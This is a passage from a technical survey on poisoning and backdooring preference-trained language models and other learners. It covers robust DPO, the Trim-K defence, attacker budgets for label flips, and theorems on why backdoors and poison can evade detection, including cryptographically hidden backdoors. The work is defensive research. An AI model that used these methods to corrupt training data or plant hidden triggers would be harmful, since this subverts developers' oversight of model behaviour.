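where d is the number of features and n the number of pairs. This error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, so random flips only make training need more data. It takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy, which is 1.6 times as many at ε = 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

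In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The average sentiment score was 0.88 under DPO and 0.99 under rDPO, as high as with clean labels. They also trained Llama-2-7b on Anthropic's preference data with ε set to 0.1. rDPO raised the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO.

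### Adversarial corruption and data coverage

An attacker who chooses which pairs to corrupt can stop the errors from cancelling out. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume strong contamination, which they call Huber contamination, so the attacker can rewrite responses as well as labels.

Their basic method represents each pair by its difference vector v. It rescales these vectors with a robust estimate of their covariance, then applies the filter algorithm to them. Next, it fits a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for the reward weights and the subset of 1 − ε of the pairs that together give the highest likelihood. Finding the best combination is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the pairs whose labels are most likely under the current weights and refitting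 the weights to those pairs, until the improvement is negligible. Finally, it passes the learned reward to a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

The guarantee bounds how far the resulting policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. The bound depends on coverage, meaning how well the clean pairs represent the ways responses can differ. If no clean pair contrasts a polite response with a rude one, a few poisoned pairs can determine what the model learns about politeness. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this approach to several agents and explains that preference data must cover differences between responses because the reward can only be learned from differences.

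| Coverage assumption | Growth of the shortfall with ε | Value at ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs differ in every direction of feature space | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.05 |
| Clean pairs cover the differences that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.27 |
| The same, and the data also cover the target policy's average features | √ε | 0.07 |

The values in the last column leave out factors that grow with the number of features and the length of the task, and more data cannot reduce them.

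The first assumption, that the coverage constant is at least 5ε, is very demanding in high dimensions. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the difference between two of them has squared length at most 4, spread across d directions. The constant therefore can't exceed 4/d, so ε can be at most 0.8/d. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.02%, or 19 pairs in 100,000. At ε = 0.5%, the theorem covers at most 160 dimensions, and even then it needs about 6 million pairs, ignoring constants.

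A backdoor can violate all three assumptions. If the trigger never occurs in clean prompts, the attacker supplies all the evidence about how to respond to it. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left fine-tuning language models to future work.

### The constant gradient shift

A label flip is a much more limited change than an arbitrary rewrite, and its effect in the log-linear model has a simple form. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) used this fact to study attacks and then to build a defence.

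A log-linear policy gives response y a probability proportional to exp(ψ(x, y)ᵀθ), where ψ is the response's feature vector and θ the weights. The normalising constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from their log ratio:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = θᵀv, with v = ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻).

Let b be the same log ratio under the reference model. The DPO loss on the pair is then −log σ(z) with z = β(θᵀv − b), and its gradient is

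g = −β·σ(−z)·v.

Reversing the label changes the signs of v, b and z, which gives

g(flipped) = β·σ(z)·v.

The difference is β[σ(z) + σ(−z)]v, which equals the constant shift βv stated earlier because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z. As training makes the model more confident in the true label, the gradient from that label shrinks, and the gradient from the flipped label, which points in the opposite direction, grows by the same amount.

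The same calculation shows why rDPO is risky against an attacker. Its correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight on every pair's gradient, so a flip changes the gradient by βv/(1 − 2ε). With ε set to 30%, each flip has 2.5 times its effect under plain DPO. This does no harm when the flips are random and their extra effects average out, but an attacker can choose flips that all move the gradient in the same direction.

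### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Yang and colleagues' defence, Trim-K, gives pair i the score sᵢ = β‖vᵢ‖, the size of the change that flipping its label would cause. The defender needs an upper limit K on the number of flips. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. The attacker can't affect the scores by flipping labels.

An example with ten pairs and one feature, politeness, shows the effect. Suppose annotators always prefer the more polite response, β is 1, and the politeness differences are 1.8, 1.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. At the start of training, σ(−z) is one half for every pair, so the average gradient is −0.31. Training moves against the gradient, so the weight on politeness rises.

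An attacker who flips the first two labels adds (1.8 + 1.6)/10 = 0.34. The gradient becomes +0.03, so training makes the model ruder. Trim-K with K = 2 deletes these two pairs. The clean gradient of the remaining eight is −0.175, and the attacker's worst option is now to flip the two pairs that score 0.5, which adds 1.0/8 = 0.125. The gradient is then −0.05, so the model still becomes more polite, but more slowly.

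Trim-K's total error in this case is 0.26, compared with 0.34 for plain DPO. It consists of 0.135 from deleting informative pairs (the trimming bias) and 0.125 from flips among the pairs that remain (the surviving attack effect). Yang and colleagues bound both parts for any choice of up to K flips. If s₍₁₎ ≥ s₍₂₎ ≥ … are the sorted scores and δ is the highest score left after trimming, then

- the trimming bias is at most [Kδ + s₍₁₎ + … + s₍K₎]/n;
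- the surviving attack effect is at most Kδ/(n − K).

In the example these limits are 0.44 and 0.125, which add up to 0.565. That is worse than plain DPO's 0.34. The total can never be lower than the worst case for plain DPO, [s₍₁₎ + … + s₍K₎]/n, because the first limit already includes that term. The formula alone can therefore never show that Trim-K beats plain DPO. Trim-K helps only if the actual trimming bias is well below its limit, as it was here.

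Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the K highest-scoring ones less weight. Among these, the pair with the r-th highest score receives weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where the defender chooses τ. The method approaches Trim-K as τ shrinks and plain DPO as τ grows. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the values in the main experiment, the weights rise from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 for the pair ranked K.

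The proof uses a bound on the gradient error to bound the error in the trained model, which requires the loss to curve upwards. Without curvature, errors could accumulate at every step, and the DPO loss flattens out when the model becomes very confident. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that training stays within a fixed distance of the reference weights. If the gradient error is at most Δ and the curvature at least μ, the weights end up within Δ/μ of those from clean training, however long training lasts.

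But the curvature μ can be very small. If β is 1 and training can change all 384 weights, as in the main experiment, μ is at most 1/384, so the bound on the weights is at least 384 times the bound on the gradient. A variant adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the reference weights θ₀. The penalty raises the curvature to μ + λ but also pulls the model away from the clean solution.

### Experiments with Trim-K

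Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They represented each response with 384 numbers from a small sentence-embedding model and trained only a log-linear policy on top. One attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores. A second, targeted attack chose flips that would push the model towards a particular unwanted policy.

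The comparison included other robust losses. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. WDPO is designed to handle differences between training and deployment data. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) classify WDPO as protecting against shifts in the whole preference distribution, while rDPO and Dr. DPO address noise in the labels or pairs.

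The table gives the KL divergence, a measure of how far each trained policy is from the clean DPO policy. Lower is better, and zero means the two policies are identical.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
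| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K does best against the attack it was built for, because it deletes every flipped pair. Against the targeted attack, it deletes only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many informative clean pairs, and does worse than plain DPO. rDPO's correction is the best defence against random flips but the worst against targeted ones. Dr. DPO fails because, once the model has learned the false labels, the clean pairs that contradict them fit badly and lose weight.

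The zeros for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K in the first column are for a defender who knows there is no attack and so sets K to 0. With K left at 48,000 on clean data, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

A second experiment repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets. The figures below come from comparing two responses per prompt instead of 100, so they are not comparable with those above.

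| Dataset | Flipped | Plain DPO | Trim-K | Regularised DPO | Regularised Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
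| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 30%, almost all of the improvement comes from regularisation rather than trimming. At 5%, a more plausible level for a real attack, the regularised methods do more damage than the flips. Yang and colleagues also fixed the attack at 20% and chose K for unregularised Trim-K by comparing against the clean model, which a real defender would not have. The best K was zero in eight of nine runs.

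### How many poisoned pairs an attacker needs

The same theory can give a lower bound on how much data an attacker must add to poison undefended training. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many preference pairs it takes to make the trained model follow a chosen target policy within a given tolerance. They assume the attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and can produce response pairs with any feature difference.

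Nika and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on this number. For RLHF that doesn't hold the model near the reference, the bounds depend on the tolerance, the number of possible situations and actions, and the size and covariance of the clean dataset. When RLHF does include that constraint, its strength β and the gap between target and reference replace the number of situations and actions. For DPO, the bounds depend on the size of the clean dataset and the squared lengths of the target and reference weight vectors. They conclude that DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack more strongly than RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the target gets further from the reference.

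In the analysis in Yang and colleagues' paper on attacks, an attacker must add pairs in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, so collecting more clean data increases the number of pairs the attacker needs.

The paper's own lower bound for label flips follows from the constant shift that each flip makes to the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target weights, summed over all pairs. Training settles at the target only if the flips cancel g. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so each flip contributes at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. For example, let β be 0.1 and let the average gradient at the target have length 0.01. With 100,000 pairs, ‖g‖ is 1,000 and the attacker needs at least 5,000 flips, or 5% of the data. The true number may be much higher, because the available vectors may not add up in the right direction.

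The bound protects best against an attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour on many prompts. A target that differs from the clean model on only a few prompts, such as a backdoor, has a small g, so the bound allows an attack with few flips.

### Corrupt annotators

The bounds so far treat every pair separately. If the defender knows who labelled what, and the attacker controls a few annotators, much stronger guarantees are possible in principle. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, study data that arrive in batches of k examples, one batch per source. A share ε of the sources is corrupt and can supply anything. The honest sources draw from distributions within η of a common one, which the defender wants to estimate. The best achievable error is of order

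η + ε/√k,

whereas without the batch labels it would be of order η + ε.

Suppose 200 annotators label 500 pairs each, and the defender wants to know how often people prefer the shorter response. The true figure is 60%, and honest annotators differ only by chance, so their individual figures have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Ten corrupt annotators (ε = 5%) never choose the shorter response. They lower the overall average by 3 points, but the median of the 200 individual figures by only about 0.14 points. Ten annotators are too few to move the median further from the centre of the honest group.

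The gain disappears when honest annotators really disagree. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2k), even with unlimited sources. If η is 0.05, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.0016 in this example, so honest disagreement lets corrupt annotators cause far more error than small batches do.

The general theorem also needs many annotators. It assumes that ε is below 1/900, though Qiao and Valiant say this limit can be relaxed slightly. Its algorithm takes time exponential in the number of possible outcomes. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a method that takes polynomial time for a fixed accuracy setting, but with slightly larger error. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes another estimator that needs on the order of N/ε² batches for N outcomes. If the defender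 sorts labels into 20 topics with two possible answers each, N is 40. At ε = 5%, the estimator then needs about 16,000 annotators, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Ranking by vote gives a simpler guarantee. Suppose all annotators compare the same two responses and a share p of the honest ones prefers the first. If every corrupt annotator votes for the second, the first still wins as long as (1 − ε)p is above one half. At ε = 5%, p must be above 52.6%, so corrupt annotators can reverse only close contests. This guarantee requires many votes on each pair. If a dataset has only one label per pair, a corrupt annotator decides every pair they receive. The guarantee also no longer applies when annotators see different pairs, because the defender then has to combine their answers through a model of the ranking.

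### From log-linear policies to large networks

The strongest results on DPO in this section assume a log-linear policy, and language models are not log-linear. Even training only a language model's last layer doesn't satisfy this assumption exactly, because the model normalises its probabilities token by token. The normalising terms differ between two responses, so they don't cancel as they did in the derivation above. The closest match in practice is the reward model in RLHF, if training changes only a linear layer on top of fixed representations. Yang and colleagues show that flips have a similar constant effect there.

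For any differentiable policy, a flip changes the pair's gradient by

β[∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

This is exact for large networks too, but the vector now changes as the model trains. A pair that scores low at the start may score high later, so scores computed in advance no longer limit the damage. The loss also stops being convex, so the argument that a small gradient error implies a small error in the weights no longer applies. The theory of rDPO has a similar problem, because Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for neural policies contains an extra term that doesn't vanish however much data the defender collects.

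Yang and colleagues also tested Trim-K on a small network with eight hidden units and 272 weights, again on top of fixed representations. When a targeted attack flipped 30% of the labels, the divergence from the clean model was 0.213 for plain DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K. With regularisation, it was 0.141 for DPO and 0.115 for Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced the divergence for regularised Trim-K to 0.106, but no theorem covers that procedure.

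## Theorems on what cannot be detected

Robust estimation limits how far poison can move an estimate, but it often leaves the poison in the data. Several theorems explain why. Some kinds of poison cannot be found with any amount of data or computing power, and finding others would take an impractical amount of computation.

### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose the clean data might come from either of two distributions, P₁ and P₂, and let t be the total-variation distance between them. An attacker who controls a share ε of the data can make the two cases look identical if there are distributions Q₁ and Q₂ for which

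(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

Suitable Q₁ and Q₂ exist whenever t is at most ε/(1 − ε). Q₁ makes up the difference wherever P₂ gives more probability than P₁, and Q₂ makes it up wherever P₁ gives more. Each needs a total of (1 − ε)t to do this, which fits within the attacker's share, ε. Any share left over goes to the same examples in both cases.

For example, suppose people prefer the shorter of two responses either 60% or 60.5% of the time, and the attacker controls 0.5% of the labels. If the true figure is 60%, the attacker always chooses the shorter response. If it is 60.5%, the attacker almost never does. Either way, 60.2% of the labels favor the shorter response. Collecting more labels would estimate the 60.2% more precisely but would not show which case is true.

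The same construction limits robust estimation. An attacker with ε = 0.5% can make two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0.0126 apart indistinguishable, so no estimator can guarantee an error below half that distance, 0.0063. The median has this worst-case error, and no estimator has a smaller one in one dimension.

A test for poison has the same weakness, so it needs outside knowledge of clean data, with an error smaller than the change the attacker makes.

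Complete knowledge may still not be enough. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a defender who knows the clean distribution P and the poison distribution Q exactly. The defender receives n examples, and a coin toss has decided whether they are clean or contain a share ε of poison. The chance of a wrong answer is at least

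½ − ½ · εn · TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total-variation distance and εn is the expected number of poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.001, the defender is wrong at least 25% of the time.

The true error can be much higher than this bound. If the poison is a bell curve shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, the distance is 0.04 and the bound is below zero, which makes it uninformative. But 500 such points among 100,000 move the average by only 0.0005 standard deviations, about a sixth of its typical random variation, so even the best test is wrong about 47% of the time.

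### The limit for a single example

Identification has its own limit. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an example x under the clean and poison distributions. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is poisoned is

εq(x) / [(1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)].

Suppose 0.5% of examples are poisoned (ε = 0.5%) and no example is more than 10 times likelier under the poison distribution q than under the clean distribution p. The chance that any given example is poisoned is then at most 0.05/(0.995 + 0.05), or 4.8%. Even a detector with access to both distributions cannot flag an example with a higher chance of being right. For that chance to reach 50%, the ratio q(x)/p(x) would have to be 199, and for it to reach 90%, the ratio would have to be 1,791.

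A limit on the ratio also sets a minimum on how much clean data is lost when removing poison. If the ratio never exceeds 10, any rule that removes half of the poison must remove at least 5% of the clean data. In the running example, removing 250 poisoned examples means deleting at least 4,975 clean ones.

Label flips often fall well within this limit. For example, if two responses have a reward gap of 2, honest annotators choose the lower-reward response 12% of the time. An attacker who controls 0.5% of the labels, spread evenly over all pairs, and always chooses the lower-reward response is about 8.4 times as likely to choose it as an honest annotator. A label favouring that response still has only a 4% chance of being poisoned, even for a defender who knows the true rewards. The chance reaches 50% only if honest annotators choose the lower-reward response no more than about one time in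 200, which requires a gap of at least 5.3 under the Bradley–Terry model.

The likelihood ratios multiply when the defender knows that several labels come from the same source. If 0.5% of annotators always choose the lower-reward response, and one annotator does so on the first three pairs of this kind, the combined ratio is about 590. This annotator then has a 75% chance of being corrupt.

### When testing succeeds and identification fails

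A defender may be able to establish that a dataset contains poison long before being able to say where it is. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study n scores, one per example. Clean scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a share ε of the scores follow the same curve with its mean moved to μ. To describe how rare and how weak the signal is, they write

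ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r·log n).

A larger β means fewer displaced scores, and a larger r means a bigger displacement. As n grows, the best possible test becomes perfectly reliable if r is above the following boundary, and worthless if r is below it:

- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned. Then ε is 0.001, β is 0.6, and the boundary is r = 0.1, which corresponds to a displacement of about 1.5 standard deviations.

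Identifying which examples are poisoned requires a much stronger signal. By the formula for a single example, an example that scores μ, the typical poisoned value, is equally likely to be poisoned or clean when ε·exp(μ²/2) is about 1, which puts μ at about 3.7 standard deviations. Picking out all 100 poisoned examples with almost no mistakes requires a μ of about 7, because the largest of 100,000 clean scores is usually around 4.4 and the lowest of 100 poisoned scores is usually about 2.5 below μ.

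The boundary of 1.5 applies in the limit of ever larger datasets. At 100,000 examples, a test needs more than 1.5. The table compares how many clean and poisoned scores lie beyond a well-chosen cutoff. The last column gives the chance that an example with a score of exactly μ is poisoned.

| Displacement μ | Cutoff | Clean scores beyond it | Poisoned scores beyond it | Chance of poison at μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
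| 1.5 | 3 | 135 | 7 | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| 3.0 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 8% |
| 3.7 | 4 | 3 | 38 | 48% |

At 1.5, the seven extra scores can't be distinguished from chance variation in the clean count, which is about 12 either way. At 3.0, a clean dataset would almost never produce 19 scores beyond the cutoff, so the defender can be confident that the data contains poison. Even then, an example with a typical poisoned score is still far more likely to be clean than poisoned.

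The defender usually doesn't know μ and so can't choose the best cutoff in advance. Higher criticism, the method in the paper's title, tries them all. For each cutoff, it counts the scores beyond it, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the standard deviation of the count under chance alone. The test statistic is the largest value over all cutoffs. Donoho and Jin proved that this works everywhere above the boundary, even when ε and μ are unknown.

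Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million scores, with 0.1% displaced by 2 standard deviations. The values of the higher criticism statistic were well separated from those for clean data, although a score with a value typical of the displaced ones had less than a 1% chance of being displaced.

These tests require knowing the exact distribution of clean scores, especially in the tails. The same review applied higher criticism to measurements of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients, after rescaling the scores because real gene data often depart from the theoretical curve. Assuming a bell curve for the rescaled scores gave a probability of about 0.00005 for a result that extreme with no real effect. Shuffling the data to estimate the same probability gave about 0.01, which is 200 times as high. A defender who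 assumes the wrong curve for clean preference data could similarly find poison that isn't there.

### When the top eigenvector carries no information

The sparse-mixture calculation assumes the defender already has a useful score for each example. A defender working with representations must first find the direction in which the poison lies, and this search can fail even when the poison would be obvious along that direction.

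Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied sample covariance matrices for data with unusual variance in a few directions. They found that the largest eigenvalue changes behaviour abruptly as that variance grows. In the version for real-valued data, clean points have variance 1 in every direction and the poison adds θ to the variance along one of them. If θ is below √(d/n), the largest eigenvalue is the same as for clean data, and the top eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the poison, so it carries no information about which points are poisoned.

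For 100,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, √(d/n) is about 0.20. Poison displaced by D adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction, so with 500 poisoned points the threshold is a displacement of 6.4 standard deviations. A defender who knew the direction could set a cutoff at 4.5 standard deviations and catch 97% of this poison, with less than one false alarm on average. The top eigenvector starts to point towards the poison only above the threshold, and the cosine of the angle between them rises gradually, to about 0.5 at a displacement of 7 and 0.9 at 10.

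The threshold for D falls with the fourth root of n, so halving the threshold takes 16 times as many examples if ε stays the same. Reducing the number of dimensions also lowers the threshold, to 2.5 with 100 dimensions, but only if the reduction keeps the direction in which the poison differs.

Other algorithms might do better than the top eigenvector, but a large class of efficient ones is also limited. A statistical-query algorithm uses only averages over the data, such as an entry of the covariance matrix or an average gradient, each with a small error, and has no access to individual examples. Most practical methods, including versions of the filter and of gradient descent, work this way or nearly so. According to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016), no efficient algorithm of this kind can estimate the mean of Gaussian data with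 an error much below ε√log(1/ε) when an attacker can both add and remove examples. Tukey's median avoids the factor √log(1/ε), but it is too slow to use.

In the hard cases, the data look exactly like clean data in every direction except one. Along that direction, the attacker makes the variance and several higher moments match those of clean data. Unless an average is aimed close to the hidden direction, it comes out almost the same as on clean data, and there are far too many directions to try. The extra error in estimating the mean is small, since √log(1/ε) is only 2.3 at ε = 0.5%. But an efficient search can miss poison that an exhaustive one would find.

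### Triggers as ordinary features

Suppose a model reproduces the proportions of responses in its training data. To plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave whenever a trigger appears, the attacker has to supply most of the training examples that contain the trigger. A defender who looked only at those examples would find most of them poisoned, so the limit for a single example doesn't protect a successful backdoor of this kind. The backdoor is still hard to find because the defender doesn't know which feature to look at, and clean data also contain a vast number of features that change the right response.

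In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct, and cats in hats are rare but plausible. Models trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added.

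They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to an image makes an ordinary ImageNet model likely to answer "tennis ball", whatever else the image shows. Instruction data contain many such triggers by design. Adding "answer in one word" to the end of a prompt, for example, should change the response greatly. A detector that flagged every short phrase with a large effect on the response would flag that instruction too.

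Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes, and describe how an attack or a real dataset can violate it.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in representation space | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that does not separate |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | A natural object such as a hat has another form |
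| Poison does not help the model on clean examples | Clean-label poison can be consistent with the clean data |
| Features that many examples share are enough for good accuracy | Models also need features that occur in only a few examples |

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's performance on an example with that feature improves when the training set contains k+1 other such examples rather than k. Under this assumption, they prove guarantees for an algorithm that finds and removes the examples containing the strongest feature. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead.

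The measurements take a lot of computation. Illustrating the definition on one small image dataset, with a red square in 1% of the pictures, required training 100,000 models on random halves of the data, although the practical algorithm uses an approximation. Every clean dataset also has a strongest feature, which may be something like a rare breed of dog, for which each extra picture helps a great deal. The method can therefore identify the most suspicious examples, but showing that someone planted them requires further evidence.

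### No detector works against every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues prove that detecting poisoned data requires assumptions. In their setting, the defender sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, but knows nothing about the attack except that poisoned examples are very different from clean ones, with a total-variation distance of at least 1 − b between the two distributions, where b is small. If the number of possible examples is infinite, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than random guessing.

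If there are only A possible examples, a detector with an error rate of at most a on every combination needs roughly

n ≥ √(b · A · log(1/(2a)))

training examples. The square root has the same origin as the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all A possibilities, and the attacker draws from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. A defender who knew the secret set would notice the poison easily. To any other defender, each poisoned example looks like an ordinary draw until some example occurs twice, and for a secret set of size bA that takes about √(bA) draws.

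Pichler and colleagues evaluated the bound for an error rate of 10% and b = 0.001. The minimum number of examples is about 10 for a small table of iris flower measurements, about a billion for a table of census records, and 10^3,697 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. For text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, so the minimum is about 10^22 examples. The same limit applies to deciding whether one particular input is poisoned.

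The theorem rules out a detector that works on all kinds of data and attacks, but not one that works on a particular kind. The paper gives a small example in which a detector projects each example onto a fixed line and checks whether the results follow the distribution expected for clean data. An attacker who knew the line replaced about half of 150 examples without changing this distribution. The check found nothing unusual (a p-value of 0.24), but the trained classifier's decision boundary moved. Pichler and colleagues add that researchers test almost all published defences only on backdoored models, so nobody knows how often these defences raise false alarms on clean ones.

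### Backdoors in unused capacity

A backdoor can also leave the model's behaviour on clean data unchanged. Consider a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its input's coordinates. If the last coordinate is zero in all clean data, its weight has no effect on clean predictions. The attacker's trigger makes this coordinate non-zero, and the poisoned examples teach the model to give it a large weight, so the model does whatever the attacker wants on inputs with the trigger.

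Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, generalise this example. They define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which the model can give any combination of labels while still answering correctly on clean data. In their setting, a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if this capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's triggers can reach. For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose clean data occupy only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. If clean representations occupied 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier would have room for at least 1,096 separate backdoors. The capacity can be zero if clean data fill a solid region in all d dimensions.

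The number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack depends on the complexity of the model and on how reliably the trigger must work. It doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so the attack can succeed even as the contamination fraction shrinks to zero. In Nika and colleagues' analysis of preference data, by contrast, an attacker who wants to replace the whole policy needs more pairs when the clean dataset is larger. The results differ because clean examples counteract a change in behaviour that they contradict, and no clean example contradicts a backdoor in an empty direction.

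*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by bounding a poisoned model's error. For a trigger that shifts every input by the same amount, the most effective direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If clean data lie within a subspace, even a tiny shift out of it can be effective.

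Guarantees about average performance offer little protection against backdoors. If a trigger occurs naturally in one prompt in 100,000 and the model fails on every one of those prompts, its average error rate rises by 0.001 percentage points. A theorem that bounds the increase in average error at about 7 percentage points, which is √ε for ε = 0.5%, would still hold if the model had thousands of such backdoors.

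Manoj and Blum also prove a positive result for a defender who knows the list of possible triggers. The defender trains the model to give the right answer under every trigger on the list, a technique called adversarial training. With enough data, either the model resists the backdoor, or the training error stays high, which shows that the dataset is corrupt. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the training error rose with the share of poison.

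They then compare the task of training a model that resists every trigger on the list with the task of removing enough poison for adversarial training to work. They prove that a method for either task can be turned into a method for the other, up to a factor of two in the tolerated contamination. A defender who wants this kind of guarantee therefore has to filter the data, while one who only wants an accurate mean does not. For text, the main obstacle is the list, which would have to include every phrase, topic and style that an attacker might use, but leave out those that should change the response.

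### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Attackers who control more than the data can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. They give two ways to plant a backdoor, both secure under standard cryptographic assumptions.

In one kind of backdoor, a company adds a hidden check, based on a digital signature, to the finished model. Only someone with the secret key can produce inputs that pass the check and change the output. A defender who can query the model but not look inside it can't find even one input on which its output differs from the original model's.

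The other construction stays hidden even when all the weights and training data are inspected. It applies to a simple type of model built on randomly chosen features. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers so that no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones. The paper suggests that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be this hard to detect, since spectral methods can find many of them.

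Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment someone uses it. In their game, the attacker picks a function and a distribution of inputs, then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then picks a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the first on at most a share κ of inputs. The defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second with the trigger, and must say which.

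The lowest chance of error that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is of order κ times the VC dimension of the class of functions, capped at the 50% of a pure guess. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every combination of labels.

The defender achieves this by relearning the function from a small sample of its own outputs. If the sample has about 1/(5κ) examples, the chance that it includes any altered input is at most 20%. The defender repeats this many times and flags an input if most of the relearned functions disagree with the original answer for it. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and κ is one in a million, the chance of error is on the order of 0.1%. But a network with billions of weights has a VC dimension in the billions or more, so the theorem guarantees nothing for such a network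 unless altered inputs are rarer than one in billions.

Limited computing power makes the defender's position worse. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. The attacker in that proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The proof assumes that the attacker can write the function directly, which someone who can only add training examples cannot do.

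### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

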